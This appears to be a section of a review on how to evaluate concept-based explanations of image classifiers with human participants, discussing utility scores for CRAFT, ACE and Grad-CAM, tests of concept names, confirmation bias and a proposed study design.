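Explanations are supposed to help people understand a model, and someone who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do with a new image. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, turned this idea into a benchmark and tested heatmap methods on 1,150 online participants. Fel and colleagues later used it for CRAFT and ACE. The test works as follows:

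1. The participant studies five images, each with the model's prediction and an explanation.
2. The participant predicts the model's output for seven new images, without explanations.
3. The participant repeats both steps twice with further images.
4. The researchers average the accuracy over the three sessions and divide it by the average accuracy of people who saw the images and predictions but no explanations. The result is the utility score.

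A score above 1 means the explanations helped. Participants must predict the model's answer, not the correct one, so knowing about wolves doesn't help when the model is wrong. The explanations are hidden during the test so that participants can't use them to work out the prediction. Colin and colleagues also included a control group that saw maps of visually striking regions, computed without the model. These maps helped little or not at all, so any benefit from real explanations doesn't come merely from having something extra to look at.

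The benchmark has three tasks. In the first, a classifier separates huskies from wolves by the background instead of the animal, and people have to work that out. In the second, a classifier sorts leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart. The third uses photographs of red foxes and kit foxes, half of which the model misclassifies. The table gives average accuracies, calculated from the published session results, with utility scores in brackets.

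| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% (1.00) | 75.2% (1.00) | 59.9% (1.00) |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 82.5% (1.34) | 82.6% (1.10) | 53.7% (0.90) |
| ACE | 71.0% (1.15) | 78.6% (1.05) | 47.0% (0.78) |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8% (1.38) | 84.6% (1.12) | 52.8% (0.88) |
| CRAFT, concepts and their heatmaps | 94.5% (1.53) | 86.1% (1.15) | 52.2% (0.87) |

The husky and wolf result is the best evidence that extracted concepts can help people understand a model. After seeing CRAFT's explanations, participants predicted the classifier's outputs almost perfectly. Without the heatmaps showing where each concept is, CRAFT was only about two points better than Grad-CAM, so much of its advantage depends on them. But the task suits concept explanations, because the classifier relies on a single large shortcut that people can easily put into words.

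CRAFT also scored highest on leaves, at 1.15, but two of the heatmap methods scored 1.13, and groups of about 30 people are too small to reliably distinguish the two scores. Utility scores from different tasks aren't directly comparable, because the maximum possible score is lower when people do better without explanations. The maximum was 1.62 on huskies and wolves and 1.33 on leaves. CRAFT closed about 86% of the gap between accuracy without explanations and perfect accuracy on huskies and wolves, and about 44% on leaves.

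Fel and colleagues evidently didn't test a new baseline group. Their figures for the baseline and all the heatmap methods are identical to those of Colin and colleagues, so they compared new participants with people tested earlier. Differences in recruitment could easily produce a gap of a few points. They are unlikely to explain the 33-point gain on huskies and wolves. (The paper also gives the number of participants on this task as 84, although its three groups add up to 76.)

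### When explanations don't help

On the fox task, people who saw CRAFT's explanations did worse than people who saw none, and people who saw ACE's did worse still. None of the nine kinds of explanation tested led to better results than no explanation. All nine were compared with the same no-explanation group, so if that group happened to do unusually well, every method would look worse than it is. CRAFT's group was also small, with only 22 people. There is no sign that the explanations helped, and it is unclear whether they did harm.

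A participant who correctly identifies every fox would match the model on only half the images, so success depends on knowing when the model makes mistakes. A list of the concepts that matter for each species may not help with this. The two species have similar ears, muzzles and fur, so many of the concepts probably raise both class scores. Measuring how much each concept contributes to the difference between the two scores might work better, but neither study tried it.

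*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reported a less favourable result for concept-based explanations in general. The researchers generated synthetic images, controlling which attributes affected the model's predictions, and asked 240 people to identify those attributes. People who simply compared images and their predictions did better than people who saw concept-based explanations. Counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the prediction to change, worked about as well as the simple comparison overall and better for some attributes.

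This doesn't contradict CRAFT's husky and wolf result, because the studies used different explanations, models and tasks. But it means a concept method should have to outperform a plain set of images with predictions, which is much easier to produce. Measuring faithfulness can't replace this comparison, because in the experiments by Colin and colleagues, none of the faithfulness scores predicted which heatmap methods would help people.

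Some newer studies leave the explanation visible during the test. In *Clarity* (2026), which examines classifiers built on named concepts, participants used a list of up to 70 concepts to judge whether the model's prediction was correct. Concepts that supported the prediction were green and those that opposed it were red. This is a realistic test of checking a single decision, but it doesn't show whether people have learned a rule they can apply to new images.

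The same paper gives an example of longer lists being less reliable. For a photograph of chaparral with 13 correct concepts, one model selected 20 concepts, 10 of them correct, and another selected 54, 11 of them correct.

### Automatic names

Fel and colleagues suggested using image-captioning models to describe groups of crops, since text might help people understand them. Several recent methods name concepts automatically. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) pairs every concept with a short phrase such as "pointy ears", and contrasts this with the unnamed regions that ICE, CRAFT and FACE highlight.

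A concept's name makes an explanation easier to read even if the name is wrong. The paper measures how the model's performance changes as important concepts are removed or restored, but these scores can't be used to detect a wrong name. If someone swapped the labels "pointy ears" and "whiskers", the concept vectors and the scores would stay the same.

*Concepts from Representations* (2026), which also describes concepts in text, asked volunteers to rate statements about its explanations from 1 to 5, including that they are visually identifiable and that they faithfully describe the image. The first is a useful check because one explanation for a foxglove was that it "is also known as the hollyhock", which a photograph can't show. That explanation is also false, since the hollyhock is a different plant.

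The rating for describing the image is less useful, because a description can fit the image but be unrelated to the prediction. "Brightly colored plumage" is true of a lorikeet whether the classifier uses the plumage, the beak or the branch the bird is sitting on.

A better test is to give the name to someone who hasn't seen the example patches. Suppose a language model names a concept "wheel". The analyst takes 40 new patches, 20 with high codes for the concept and 20 with codes of zero, and asks people to select the wheels. The pattern of answers shows what is wrong with the name:

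| High-code patches selected | Zero-code patches selected | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 | the name fits |
| 18 of 20 | 15 of 20 | the name is too broad, and the concept may be a particular kind of wheel |
| 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | the name is too narrow, and the concept may include other round objects |

The same test works for names written by people, so the analyst can check whether they are better than the language model's names. If a second language model makes the selections, people should repeat at least part of the test, because the two models may share an association that people don't have.

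### Selected examples and confirmation bias

Most studies show people the patches in which a concept is strongest. ICE used five examples per concept and HU-MCD used ten. ICE also took its test images from the 10% in which the concept was strongest. Using the strongest examples is a reasonable way to test whether a concept has a clear theme, but it leaves the weaker patches untested. If 400 crops contain a concept and the ten strongest all show wheels, the name "wheel" is based on only 2.5% of the crops. The concept might be active on manhole covers in many of the others, which participants don't see.

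Contrasting examples can help people see where a concept ends. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes earlier experiments on single neurons in which participants saw nine images that activated a neuron strongly and nine that activated it least, then had to select the matching image. For concepts, patches with medium activation should be more informative than the weakest ones, which may have nothing in common with the concept.

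Researchers can also bias a study by choosing which concepts to show. *FaCT* avoided this in its user study by drawing 200 concepts at random, half from an early layer and half from a late one, and added 60 single channels for comparison. To test whether marking the relevant part of each image helped, it showed each concept with and without the marking, but never both ways to the same person. Each of the 38 participants answered only 46 of the 460 questions, so each question received about four answers. The instructions also included examples of interpretable and uninterpretable concepts, which makes the answers more consistent, but partly by teaching participants the researchers' standard.

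Selected patches can also encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits what one already believes. Fel and colleagues argue that CRAFT reduces this bias because it never uses the dataset's labels. That helps during extraction, but the person naming the concepts still knows that the class is "chain saw" and may see a saw blade in any grey, elongated shape. Analysts could hide the class name from the people naming the concepts and mix in groups of random patches. If people confidently name the random groups too, their names for the real concepts are weak evidence that they understand them.

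### Concepts that have no human name

A network may not divide images the way people do, so when a concept fails a naming test, the extraction may have gone wrong or it may have found something real that people have no word for. Unnamed concepts can still be important. ACE's incoherent concepts never ranked among the top five for a class, but in Grobrügge and colleagues' study, people couldn't recognise about a third of the influential HU-MCD concepts they judged. Dropping such concepts makes an explanation easier to understand but less complete. For patch e of the toy matrix, an explanation that left out concept 2 because nobody could name it would account for only two thirds of the class score.

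People may be able to learn a concept that they can't name, such as a particular curve or change in texture. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a study of features in large vision models, tests the two abilities separately. In both tasks, participants see images that activate a feature, heatmaps of where it is active, and a synthetic image generated to activate it as strongly as possible. One task asks them to describe the feature in their own words, and the other asks them to click where they expect it to appear in a new image.

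An analyst who finds such a concept can give it a neutral label, such as "concept 7", and report its importance and example patches. If people can neither name nor locate the concept, giving it a plausible name would hide the fact that the model uses a pattern people don't yet understand.

### A study design

The following design avoids most of these problems:

1. **Choose the concepts at random.** Decide on the number of concepts before anyone looks at them, and draw some from the most important ones and some from the rest. Keep those that look meaningless.
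2. **Use new photographs.** Take the test patches from images that played no part in the extraction, and include patches with high, medium and low codes.
3. **Make the odd patch difficult.** Take it from another concept of the same class and match its size and general colour. Include hand-labelled concepts and random groups, which show what very good and very poor results look like on this test.
4. **Test names on other people.** Have some participants write names without knowing the class, and have others use only those names to select patches. Put automatic names through the same test.
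5. **Test predictions against real alternatives.** Randomly assign people, during the same period, to see images with predictions only, heatmaps, concepts, or concepts whose example patches have been shuffled. If shuffled concepts work as well as real ones, the content of the explanation isn't what helps.
6. **Include the model's mistakes.** Hide the explanations during the test, and report accuracy separately for images that the model classifies correctly and incorrectly. Otherwise people can do well by naming the object and assuming that the model is right.
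7. **Recruit enough people.** If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, which is within the range of the ICE study, an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups requires about 35 people in each. A 5-point difference requires about 140.
8. **Don't exclude people for low scores.** Use separate attention checks, because a low score may mean that the concepts are bad. In the analysis, allow for differences between concepts as well as between people, since a thousand answers about five concepts are still evidence about only five concepts.
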